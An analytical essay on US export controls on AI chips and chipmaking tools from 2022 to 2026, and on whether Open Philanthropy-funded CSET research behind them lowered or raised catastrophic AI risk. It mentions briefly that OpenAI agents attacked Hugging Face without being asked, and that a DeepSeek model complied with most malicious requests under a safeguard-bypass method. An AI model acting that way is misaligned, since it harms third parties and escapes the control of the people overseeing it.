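# Valuing the research behind US chip export controls when their effect on AI risk is disputed

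## The chip controls, the research behind them and what it means to value it

Since October 2022 the United States has required exporters to get a government licence before sending China the most powerful chips used in artificial intelligence (AI), or the machines that make such chips. Export controls, which are rules that require a licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad, are much older than AI, but these cut off a whole commercial industry. Reuters, in *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, calls them the biggest shift in decades in US policy on technology exports to China.

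Some of the thinking behind the controls came from researchers whose funders worried about the long-run dangers of AI. The gravest of those dangers is catastrophic risk, the probability of an outcome that kills a large share of humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. People who share this worry disagree about whether the controls lowered that probability by slowing a rival or raised it by intensifying a race and harming cooperation between the two countries most able to build advanced AI. The value of the research depends on who is right and on how much of the policy the research caused.

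### Why AI depends on special chips and a few suppliers

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numerical settings, and nearly all of the work is multiplying large tables of numbers. An ordinary processor runs a few streams of instructions very fast. Graphics chips, which the American company Nvidia first sold for video games, suit this work far better because they do thousands of simple multiplications at once. People in the field call the resulting computing power "compute". Large models need so much of it that developers link thousands of chips together. Besides being fast, these chips must exchange results quickly, and each needs a fast supply of data from memory. Manufacturers build high-bandwidth memory by stacking layers of memory and placing the stack next to the processor. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the controls from the Center for Strategic and International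 Studies, a Washington think tank, says this memory raised the rate of supply from about 25 gigabytes per second to 3.35 terabytes per second.

A chip holds billions of transistors. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), only a handful of firms have the equipment and factories to produce the most advanced chips. Every stage of production is concentrated in a few companies. Nvidia and AMD design most of the leading AI chips but own no factories, so they rely on manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan. Two American firms, Synopsys and Cadence, and the German-owned Siemens EDA lead the market for chip design software. ASML of the Netherlands sells the most advanced lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan supply much of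 the other equipment. In high-bandwidth memory, CSIS put the 2023 market shares at 53 per cent for SK Hynix, 38 per cent for Samsung and 9 per cent for Micron.

Money alone is not enough to enter these markets, at least not quickly. The machines need constant support from the supplier's engineers, who give advice, make repairs and bring spare parts, so a factory that loses its supplier may have to slow down or stop even if it keeps the machines. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis of the October 2022 rule, says that programmers had built their work on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and that a customer who left Nvidia had to solve again many problems that CUDA solves for free. It includes an estimate that Nvidia had 95 per cent of AI chip sales in China at the time.

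### Licences and the foreign direct product rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs US export controls. Whether an American company must apply to BIS for a licence to ship a listed item depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the use. BIS maintains the Commerce Control List, which covers controlled goods and technology, and the Entity List, which names companies and institutions that face additional restrictions.

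BIS also announces in advance how it will review each kind of licence application. Under a "presumption of approval", applicants can expect to get a licence. Under "case-by-case" review, officials decide each application on its merits. A "presumption of denial" is legally only a licence requirement, but CSIS describes it as a ban in practice. The government can therefore open or close a trade by changing its review policy, without changing the list of controlled goods.

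US export law applies beyond the American border. The chip controls would achieve little otherwise, since most advanced chips come from factories in Asia. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*, a law-firm briefing, lists what the law covers: goods of American origin, anything that leaves the United States, foreign goods with more than a set share of American content (generally 25 per cent), and certain foreign goods that are the "direct product" of American technology or equipment. The foreign direct product rule adds the last category, which extends the controls to companies that have no American owner and no American customer.

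US export controls can cover a chip that contains no American parts and never enters the United States. If a Shanghai company designs an AI chip with American software and pays a Taiwanese factory to make it on American machines, the software and the machines each give BIS grounds to treat the chip as subject to US law. The factory then needs a US licence to deliver the chip. If it delivers without one, it risks losing access to American equipment, which, according to CSIS, no advanced chip factory can do without.

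In December 2024 BIS applied the same logic to chipmaking machines. Under the new version, a machine built abroad can fall under US law if it contains even one American chip, and BIS told exporters to presume that every such machine contains one. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* concludes that the rule affects virtually every piece of chipmaking equipment in the world, though BIS exempted companies from some allied countries.

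### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The controls have changed nearly every year, and not always in the same direction.

- On 7 October 2022 BIS put advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools bound for China under licence, in most cases with a presumption of denial. A chip fell under the rule if it could perform 300 trillion operations per second and also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second.
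- In October 2023 BIS dropped the test of data exchange, which Nvidia had met by redesigning its chips for China, and added a test of performance relative to the chip's size. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) records two further extensions, to some 40 more countries and to any company, wherever it operates, whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China.
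- On 2 December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, extended the foreign direct product rule to tools and added about 140 companies to the Entity List.
- In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It required licences for advanced chips worldwide, sorted countries into tiers with different allowances and for the first time controlled model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes what followed in May 2025: shortly before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.
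- In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China to fit under the 2023 limits. It reversed the ban that summer, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales in China.
- In December 2025 President Trump said that he would allow sales to China of the H200, a considerably stronger Nvidia chip, with 25 per cent of the proceeds going to the United States. In January 2026 BIS moved the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review.
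- On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule on remote access, which took effect three days later. The rule also formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule.

Remote access means using chips in somebody else's data centre, usually by renting time on them. A Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could rent them in Singapore or Malaysia, and BIS had earlier advised that a company that only provides computing power is not exporting anything. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) treats the new rule as a significant departure from that advice, and notes that BIS had previously backed a bill to give it authority over such services, apparently because it thought it needed one. The new rule may therefore have a weaker legal basis than the earlier ones.

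Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies from China, or from other countries under a US arms embargo, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that linked data centres count as one, and that chips already in place can come under the rule if their owner starts renting them to such customers. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles, so the 2022 threshold of 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers comes to 4,800 units. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large models in 2023 and 2024, performs roughly 990 trillion such operations per second, which comes to about 15,800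 units. The 12 million limit is therefore equal to a little over 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) also gives a figure of about 750 H100s or H200s. That is a small cluster compared with those of frontier AI developers, who use tens of thousands of chips or more.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes the main exception, which is for systems that only recommend products or content to users. It also describes the main extension, a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with exemptions for certain American-related or approved parties. According to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*, the Commerce Department said the purpose was to stop companies from getting round the existing controls through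 third countries.

By late 2026 the government had eased controls on direct chip sales to China and tightened those on indirect routes. On 19 November the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the government's licensing data, as announced in the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Reuters reports that the data show approvals for nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026. Approval does not guarantee delivery, however. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

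Congress may soon tighten the limits on direct chip sales to China again. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach three bills to the annual defence package. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips on the level of Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips, and the Match Act would restrict more chipmaking tools. None was yet law.

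### The research and the money behind it

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, opened in January 2019 under Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence community's research agency. Its aim was to give policymakers technical analysis of new technologies, beginning with AI. Within two years its researchers were publishing detailed studies of the chip supply chain and arguing for controls on parts of it. Several of them later joined the administration that wrote the October 2022 rule. Matheny also sat on the National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body that Congress created in 2018. The commission's final report, in March 2021, covered the same subject and reached a much wider audience in Washington.

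CSET owed its existence to one funder, Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. The funder's grant page, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, lists $55 million over five years in January 2019, followed by general support grants of $8 million in January 2021 and $38.92 million over three years in August 2021. The three grants total $101.92 million. They funded the whole centre, and chip research was only part of its work, so the total is an upper limit on what these grants spent on chip research and probably far above the true figure.

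Open Philanthropy wrote in 2019 that national security officials were often too focused on technological superiority, and that its "single-minded pursuit" could make accidents and arms-race dynamics much worse. It made the grant in the hope that better-informed officials would take those dangers seriously. It called the grant an excellent bet within its "hits-based" approach, in which it accepts that many grants will achieve little in return for a few very large successes. It also warned that the grant could do harm by drawing government attention to AI too early. Critics who think the controls fed an arms race can therefore quote Open Philanthropy, which had written down their main fear before the centre published anything.

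### How to put a value on research of this kind

As far as catastrophic risk is concerned, the value of the research is the product of two factors:

value of the research = causal share × effect of the policy on risk

The policy's effect is the probability of catastrophe without the controls minus the probability with them, so it is negative if the controls made catastrophe more likely. Basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, are a convenient unit. The causal share is the fraction of this effect that would not have occurred without the research, normally between 0 and 1. It is zero if officials would have written the same rule in the same month anyway, and partial if the research brought the rule forward by a year or made it stricter.

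Suppose, purely for illustration, that the research was responsible for a quarter of the controls' effect and that the controls cut the risk of catastrophe by 4 basis points. The research then cut the risk by 1 basis point, or 1 in 10,000, which would be an extraordinary return on $100 million. If the controls instead raised the risk by 4 basis points, the research raised it by 1 basis point.

Funders of policy research seldom work through both factors. The final outcome is years away and hard to measure, so they judge influence by checking whether officials read the papers, whether a recommendation became law, and whether former staff hold important posts. For most causes this is a reasonable shortcut. A campaign for mosquito nets may have changed nothing, but it is very unlikely to have spread malaria, so more influence is at worst useless and usually good. Funders who use this shortcut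 measure only the causal share and assume that the other factor is positive. When that factor may be negative, a think tank with three times the influence of another has done either three times the good or three times the damage, and a funder cannot tell which from a list of its successes in Washington.

Uncertainty about whether the controls raised or lowered the risk also matters more here than uncertainty about how much the research influenced them. If the causal share stays at a quarter and the effect is 4 basis points in either direction, someone who is 60 per cent confident that the controls lowered the risk should expect a reduction of 0.8 basis points (0.6 × 4 minus 0.4 × 4) and value the research at a quarter of that, or 0.2. At 50 per cent confidence the value is zero, and at 40 per cent it is minus 0.2. A modest change of opinion about the controls can therefore turn a good grant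 into a bad one, while new evidence about the research's influence changes only the size of the value, as long as the causal share stays above zero.

The formula can mislead because it treats the policy as a single thing. Controls on chips and controls on chipmaking tools may have had different, perhaps even opposite, effects, and the research may have contributed more to one than to the other. If officials would have restricted chips anyway, and the research persuaded them to add the tools, then its value depends almost entirely on what the tool controls did. When the parts differ like this, one has to multiply share by effect for each part separately and add the results. The rules also kept changing after 2022, and it would be odd to credit or blame a 2020 paper for the sale of H200s in 2026.

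The government's stated aims also don't establish whether the controls raise or lower AI risk. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the press release for the first rule, justifies the controls as a response to China's military modernisation, including weapons of mass destruction, and its surveillance of its own citizens. It does not mention accidents with advanced AI or the loss of human control over it. The controls could fully achieve their stated aims and still raise the risk that the funder cared about, or fail to achieve them and still lower it.

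There are four competing views of the research. The first is that it lowered AI risk, because the controls slowed China and preserved an American lead (the time by which the best American systems are ahead of China's), which cautious developers can use to work on safety. The second is that it raised AI risk, because the controls made the competition more hostile, pushed China to build its own chip industry and made agreements between the two governments harder to reach. The third is that nobody can know whether it raised or lowered AI risk, because the controls have so many indirect effects that work in opposite directions. The fourth is that the research should be judged ex ante, by what its authors and funders could have known at the time, and by the expertise and institutions it left behind, rather than ex post, by how the controls turned out.

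## The case that the research lowered AI risk

The case for the research rests on the case for the controls. Its best-known advocate is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. In early January 2025 he and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, called for strong export controls in The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Can Keep America’s AI Advantage* (2025). Weeks later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones at a lower reported cost, which raised doubts about whether the controls worked. Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* argued that the controls now mattered even more. A year later he told an interviewer at Davos that selling advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO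 Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). Tarun Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in export controls because it competes with Chinese developers. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University made this point about Amodei's latest proposals. Amodei is also not wholly independent of the research. In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he thanks Jason Matheny, the first director of CSET, among others, for comments. These facts don't make the argument wrong, but they are reasons to check its steps rather than rely on who supports it.

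The argument runs as follows:

1. The most capable AI will continue to need enormous numbers of advanced chips.
2. China can neither make nor smuggle enough of them, so well-enforced controls keep it short.
3. The shortage keeps Chinese developers behind the best American ones.
4. The world is safer while they are behind.

Amodei argues that efficiency doesn't reduce the demand for chips, so DeepSeek's efficiency only appeared to refute the first step. If a new technique halves the cost of training a model of a given quality, companies spend as much or more on a better model, because better models are worth so much. He expected AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. On smuggling, he argues that a country can hide $1 billion of purchases but would struggle to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion.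 Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) supports the third step by claiming that researchers need chips to discover better techniques, so a shortage also slows the search for ways around it.

People who worry about catastrophic risk can accept all of this and still reject the fourth step. Supporters of that step have four separate reasons for it.

### Fewer developers at the frontier

Each additional company that can build the most powerful models adds a place where an accident could start and a party that would have to join any agreement to slow down. Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology, that three to five American companies could build models at or near the frontier, and that DeepSeek had now added a Chinese one. Suppose each of five developers had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Keeping one out would cut the total risk from about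 0.5% to about 0.4%.

Anthropic argues that Chinese developers are also less careful than American ones. It says only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. It also cites a test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. Chinese developers also often publish their model weights, and anyone who downloads them can remove any safeguards.

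The controls may only delay this danger, because a developer that is a year behind can still publish an equally dangerous model a year later. American developers can be careless too. The incident that alarmed Amodei most in 2026 was an attack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked the agents to attack it.

Whether the controls can keep China from the frontier depends on how many chips a frontier model takes. In CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas points out that China needs only enough chips in one place for one developer, not as many as the United States has in total. He puts the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at about 25,000 graphics chips, and thought China could gather enough to match clusters of several hundred thousand. By 2030 a single frontier model may take millions, and he expects that combining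 smuggled, downgraded and home-made chips will no longer be enough. On this account, the controls become more effective as frontier models require more chips. If China responds by pooling its chips, it may also end up with fewer frontier developers, though probably with one that is closer to the state.

### A longer lead to spend on safety

A developer that stops for six months to fix a dangerous fault falls four months behind if its lead was two months, but stays a year ahead if its lead was 18 months. Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing the loopholes in the controls and stopping Chinese developers from copying the abilities of American models. It puts the current lead at several months or more. In a closer race, it argues, companies would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate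 for fear of falling behind.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) describes what developers could do with the time. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of that period, unlike current ones, could not act coherently in the world, so researchers could learn little from them about how powerful AI goes wrong. He believes that if slowing down now gained even a year or two before models reach critical levels of ability, and developers used it for alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. His plan includes tight controls on chips and tools because, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* summarises it, a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake. In an earlier interview with Axios, reported by Finviz, he said more bluntly that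 cutting off the supply chain would give "the time and the buffer" to deal with the dangers.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* mainly defends safety rules, but it also recommends preserving the American advantage in compute for as long as possible. If that advantage is large, the US can more easily accept rules that slow developers down a little.

This mechanism works only if the leader slows down, but in the 2025 essay Amodei also described a use for a temporary lead that would require going faster. AI systems can help build better AI systems, so the country in front might turn a short lead into a lasting one. It couldn't use the same months both to extend its lead and to be cautious. A lead over China also does nothing to stop American companies from racing each other. Amodei's plan therefore includes limits that companies in democratic countries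 would agree among themselves, though he admits that some of these would be legally difficult without government support.

### Less power for an authoritarian state

Amodei's 2025 essay is mostly about power. If China obtained millions of chips, he wrote, both countries would have AI capable of very rapid scientific and technical progress, and China might direct more of its talent and money to military uses. That, together with its industrial base, could give China a commanding lead in everything. If China could not get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines.

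Anthropic also argues that AI could make repression easier. Authoritarian rulers have always needed large numbers of people to watch, arrest and punish others, which has limited what they could do. AI systems could take over that work. A government that no longer depended on its own police and soldiers might be almost impossible to remove, so this danger counts as a catastrophic risk even if nobody loses control of an AI system. Semafor reports that Amodei, in his early 2026 essay on the "adolescence" of AI, listed repression by autocratic states alongside AI seizing power and individuals making biological weapons.

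The argument assumes that the leading countries will use AI differently. Amodei recognizes that the United States could misuse it too. He wants to ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and stop the government from buying Americans' data in bulk, and he worries that neither governments nor companies can safely control AI alone. But the export controls concentrate power in the United States whether or not Congress passes such laws. Their benefit is therefore the danger of Chinese dominance minus the danger of American dominance, and in his essays Amodei puts much more effort into describing the first than into measuring the second.

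### Leverage and verification

The last mechanism is the only one in which China might eventually get the chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built on the existing export controls. An international agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and countries would have a reason to join because those without a certificate could not import advanced chips.

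Inspectors could also use the chips to check that members kept their word. Belfield would begin by giving every advanced chip a unique identity and entering it in a register. He would then add random audits and records of each change of owner, followed by security features in the chips themselves. To look for secret training runs, auditors could send coded challenges to randomly selected chips in a data centre. A chip that failed to respond in time might be doing work its owner had not declared, and the auditor would learn nothing else about that work. The scheme is feasible because the supply chain is concentrated. Belfield notes that many steps in it have one to three companies, while each of the goods covered by nuclear export rules has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He also says that the scheme would be much less attractive if AI progress stopped depending so heavily on compute.

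Leverage requires offering something in return, and supporters differ on what to offer. In Belfield's scheme, a country earns chips by accepting inspection. Amodei wants a coalition of democracies that shares chips and tools among its members and denies them to everyone else. He hopes the whole world will eventually join, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he wants to seek coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Anthropic expects talks to go best when the American advantage is large. But China gains no chips by complying if Washington will never relax the controls, and relaxing them would reduce the shortage on which the other three mechanisms depend.

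Two months after the first rule, Lawfare's *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022, also carried by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank) asked whether the United States had squandered future leverage by acting when it did. A government that has already cut off supply can't threaten to do so again. It can offer to restore supply, but that offer is worth less as China's own chip industry advances.

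### Why early research could have late effects

Chip controls begin to affect a country's AI models after roughly one to two years, because a developer needs perhaps 6 to 12 months to buy and install chips and another 6 to 18 months to build a model with them. Controls on chipmaking tools take longer. A factory keeps the machines it already has, so it runs short only when it tries to expand or make more advanced chips, and the missing chips affect AI a year or two after that. New tool controls would therefore take about five years to affect Chinese models. Counting from October 2022, the chip controls would have begun to matter in about 2024 and the tool controls in about 2027. Controls on memory and design software would fall in between.

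The effects of the tool controls may also last much longer. The most important of these tools are extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. China has had no access to them since 2019. Its leading manufacturer, SMIC, uses older machines that need several exposures to make each fine pattern, which is slower and spoils more chips. China has been trying to make its own lithography machines for over twenty years, with very little commercial success by 2025. If it still lacks extreme ultraviolet machines well into the 2030s, decisions from the early 2020s will limit its compute throughout that period. CSIS mentions reports that Huawei is testing a prototype and aims for volume production in 2027, which would shorten the period considerably.

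Most of the research's benefit could come long after publication. If a paper persuaded officials to restrict chipmaking machines in 2022 instead of 2024, it kept two years' worth of them out of Chinese factories, where they would have gone on making chips for years. But the research deserves little credit for the ban on extreme ultraviolet machines, which dates from the year CSET opened.

The value of slow-acting controls also depends on when dangerous AI arrives. If it arrives in the 2030s, the tool controls may matter more than the chip controls. But in 2025 Amodei thought it most likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028. The tool controls would have barely begun to work by then, so nearly all the benefit would have to come from the chip controls, and the people who make the case most urgently have the least reason to value early research on tools.

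### What the grants would have bought

On this view, the research could be worth its cost even if it had very little influence. The three grants to CSET came to about $102 million. If health charities could save a life for $5,000, the same money would have saved about 20,400 lives. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, cutting its probability by one basis point saves 800,000 lives in expectation, so the grants match the charities if they cut it by about a fortieth of a basis point. If the controls cut the risk by 20 basis points, the research breaks even if it caused only about an eighth of one per cent of that reduction. If it caused 5 per cent, the grants saved about 40 times as many lives in expectation as the charities would have. This estimate leaves out the cost of the controls to chipmakers and their customers. It also leaves out future generations, and counting them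 would raise the value enormously.

The estimate of 20 basis points depends on the leader behaving well. Having fewer developers could help even if the remaining ones were no more careful. The other three mechanisms work only if the United States slows down when it could race, restrains its own use of AI, or offers China an agreement worth accepting. If the chance of such conduct is one in four, and the controls do nothing for safety otherwise, the expected reduction falls to 5 basis points and the break-even share rises to about half of one per cent, which is still very low. On this reckoning, the grants lose their value only if a badly used lead, or China's response to the controls, makes catastrophe more likely than it would have been without the controls.

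## The case that the research raised AI risk

Critics think China's response to the controls makes catastrophe more likely. Even if the controls slowed Chinese developers, they could still have increased the danger by convincing Beijing that AI was a contest it had to win.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) explains why such a contest is dangerous. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. By the paper's definition, a country races if its main aim in AI policy is to reach AGI first. It then avoids slowing its own developers and tries to slow everyone else's. The paper does not discuss chip controls, but they are plainly an attempt to slow other countries' developers.

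Racing undermines safety research in two ways. Tests for dangerous abilities achieve little if the developer will release the model regardless of the results. And if racing doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models before it is replaced. Other dangers need laws or treaties, which take time no matter how good the technology is.

### A signal that AI decides national power

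A government that gives up billions of dollars in its own companies' sales to deny a rival a product must think the product is very important. Chinese officials who doubted in 2022 that AI would decide national power could infer from the controls that Washington believed it would.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game to show how beliefs about a rival can start a race. In the game, two countries each choose to race or hold back. The table gives the payoffs as supporters of racing see them, and then as the two authors see them.

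| | Both hold back | One races alone | One holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of racing | 3 each | 4 | 0 | 2 each |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | 5 each | 3 | 0 | 1 each |

With the first set of payoffs, racing is the better choice whatever the other country does. The authors then lower the payoff when both race because of the risk of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone because a lead may not bring dominance. They raise the payoff for mutual restraint because cooperation has benefits of its own. With the revised payoffs, each country should hold back if it trusts the other to do so.

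The payoffs determine how much China must trust the US to hold back. If Beijing thinks Washington will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 5*p* to China and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so China should hold back when *p* is above one third. At even odds, holding back is worth 2.5 and racing 2. If the controls cut Beijing's estimate to one in five, racing is worth 1.4 and holding back 1, although none of the payoffs has changed. The authors warn that only the order of their numbers matters, so the threshold of one third is illustrative. But the game shows how a country that prepares for a race could start one by making its rival doubt that it will hold back.

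This argument assumes that China was not already racing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think it still isn't, at least in public. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They argue that China may feel compelled to race if that story takes hold. They mention the chip controls only once, citing the repeated loosening of the controls as a sign that the United States has not consistently been racing either.

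### Chinese chips and efficient methods

Before the controls, a Chinese AI company had little reason to buy Chinese chips, because Nvidia's were better and its programmers already used CUDA. The controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers who could not go elsewhere, and gave the state a security reason to subsidise them. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, cites an April 2025 meeting at which President Xi Jinping urged officials to master high-end chips and basic software. If China succeeds, the controls would have achieved some years of delay, but the United States would permanently lose its influence over Chinese compute. Schemes such as Belfield's, in which countries accept inspection in return for chips, would also lose much of their appeal.

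The shortage also gives Chinese developers a reason to do more with fewer chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but argues that developers are adapting. It attributes DeepSeek's cheap model to better memory management and synthetic data. As efficient methods become public, more groups can train a dangerous model, and inspectors who count chips will miss more of those groups.

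Abiri makes a similar argument and cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies, in which those affected by the controls spent more on research and filed more patents. He does not say whether these were Chinese companies or foreign ones that had lost Chinese customers, and the finding would support his point only if they were Chinese. Developers everywhere also have commercial reasons to save compute, so the controls can't explain all of China's progress in efficiency.

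The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found that, by early 2026, easing the controls did not appear to be changing China's drive to make its own chips, though the policy was ostensibly meant to keep Chinese companies on American-designed ones. Critics can take this as evidence that the damage from the controls is permanent, but it also fits the supporters' view that China would have pursued self-sufficiency whatever Washington did.

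### Leverage spent before any bargain

In September 2022 the United States could still have offered China continued access to chips in exchange for safety testing, inspections or limits on the largest training runs. A month later it cut off the supply without asking for anything in return. Critics think this wasted the best bargaining position Washington was likely to have. When the Trump administration reopened sales with the H200, it asked for a share of the proceeds rather than safety measures.

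Supporters reply that China will only agree to a pause if the alternative is a race it expects to lose, and that a country should not disarm before the treaty is signed. But Chinese leaders are unlikely to accept permanent inferiority in AI, so a lasting agreement would probably have to set the same ceiling for both countries. The further ahead the United States is, the more it gives up by accepting that ceiling. Controls that widen the American lead may therefore make Washington less willing to sign a deal, even as they make China more interested in one.

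Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want international agreements with real enforcement, and suggest severe economic sanctions as one possible starting point. Chip controls could serve as such a sanction if they punished a country for breaking an agreement, but no such agreement existed between 2022 and 2026.

### Cooperation on AI and other dangers

Abiri describes how each government's stance gives the other a reason to avoid binding limits. American officials expect authoritarian rivals to ignore a global pause or strict caps on frontier models, so they reject both and back chip controls instead. Beijing endorses responsible AI in general terms but warns against any framework that might contain its progress. In July 2023 its ambassador told the UN Security Council that "a certain developed country" was seeking technological hegemony and maliciously obstructing other countries' development. A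 Chinese official who believes this will tend to see American safety proposals as another way to hold China back.

The harm could reach beyond AI. *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks how far confrontation over security hampers cooperation on climate change, pandemics and space governance. If the controls led the US and China to stop sharing data, and a pandemic spread further as a result, that would count against the controls even if AI never harmed anyone. Many of the people who debate the chip research in these terms write on the forum, which is part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

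Supporters answer that countries can compete and cooperate at the same time if different people do each. *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, an essay by someone who works on the controls, notes that the US government and the think tank RAND deal with controls, while groups such as METR and Concordia lead the contacts with China. Some of these contacts, such as those on companies' safety frameworks, succeeded while the controls were in force. A Cold War precedent, which Rendall and colleagues mention for a different purpose, also supports this view. The United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because neither side gained if the other lost control of its own. The same reasoning applies to methods of keeping AI under control, but less well to limits on how powerful AI may become, where each side fears that the other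 will cheat.

### A cheaper war over Taiwan

A Chinese attack on Taiwan would probably stop production at the factories that make most of the world's advanced chips. As long as Chinese AI companies relied on those factories, Beijing had a reason to leave them alone. The controls weakened that reason, because if China already can't buy the best chips, it loses less when production stops, while the United States and its allies lose as much as before. A government that thinks it is falling behind could even see destroying its rival's supply as an advantage. War between two nuclear powers would be a catastrophic risk in itself, and each would probably rush AI into military use.

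The controls cover only the most advanced chips, however, and China buys many others from Taiwan. China would also lose lives, trade and perhaps its navy in an invasion, so chips are only one part of the deterrent. *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China* finds it plausible that cutting ties in critical industries makes war more likely, but calls the evidence that trade promotes peace surprisingly mixed. It also says the controls could make war less likely for now, if war is most likely when one power is about to overtake another and the controls postpone that moment.

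Rendall and colleagues argue that the AI race itself would add to existing tensions over Taiwan and make a crisis there more likely to become a war. States have often started preventive wars when they feared that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. But Rendall and colleagues doubt that either government would attack a nuclear power over something that looks as harmless as work on AI, unless it could see that the rival's systems were improving themselves very rapidly.

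### The charge against the researchers

The objections so far are to the controls, and they apply to the researchers only through their influence on the rules. Another accusation concerns how the researchers argued for the controls. To persuade officials to restrict chips, they had to explain why chips mattered, and the obvious explanation was that AI would decide the balance of power and that China must not lead. An official who accepts this will apply it to much more than export licences, because it is an equally good argument against safety laws that slow American companies or a treaty that limits both countries. Officials could also go on believing it after the controls are gone, even though BIS can rescind a rule in a day, as it did with the Diffusion Rule.

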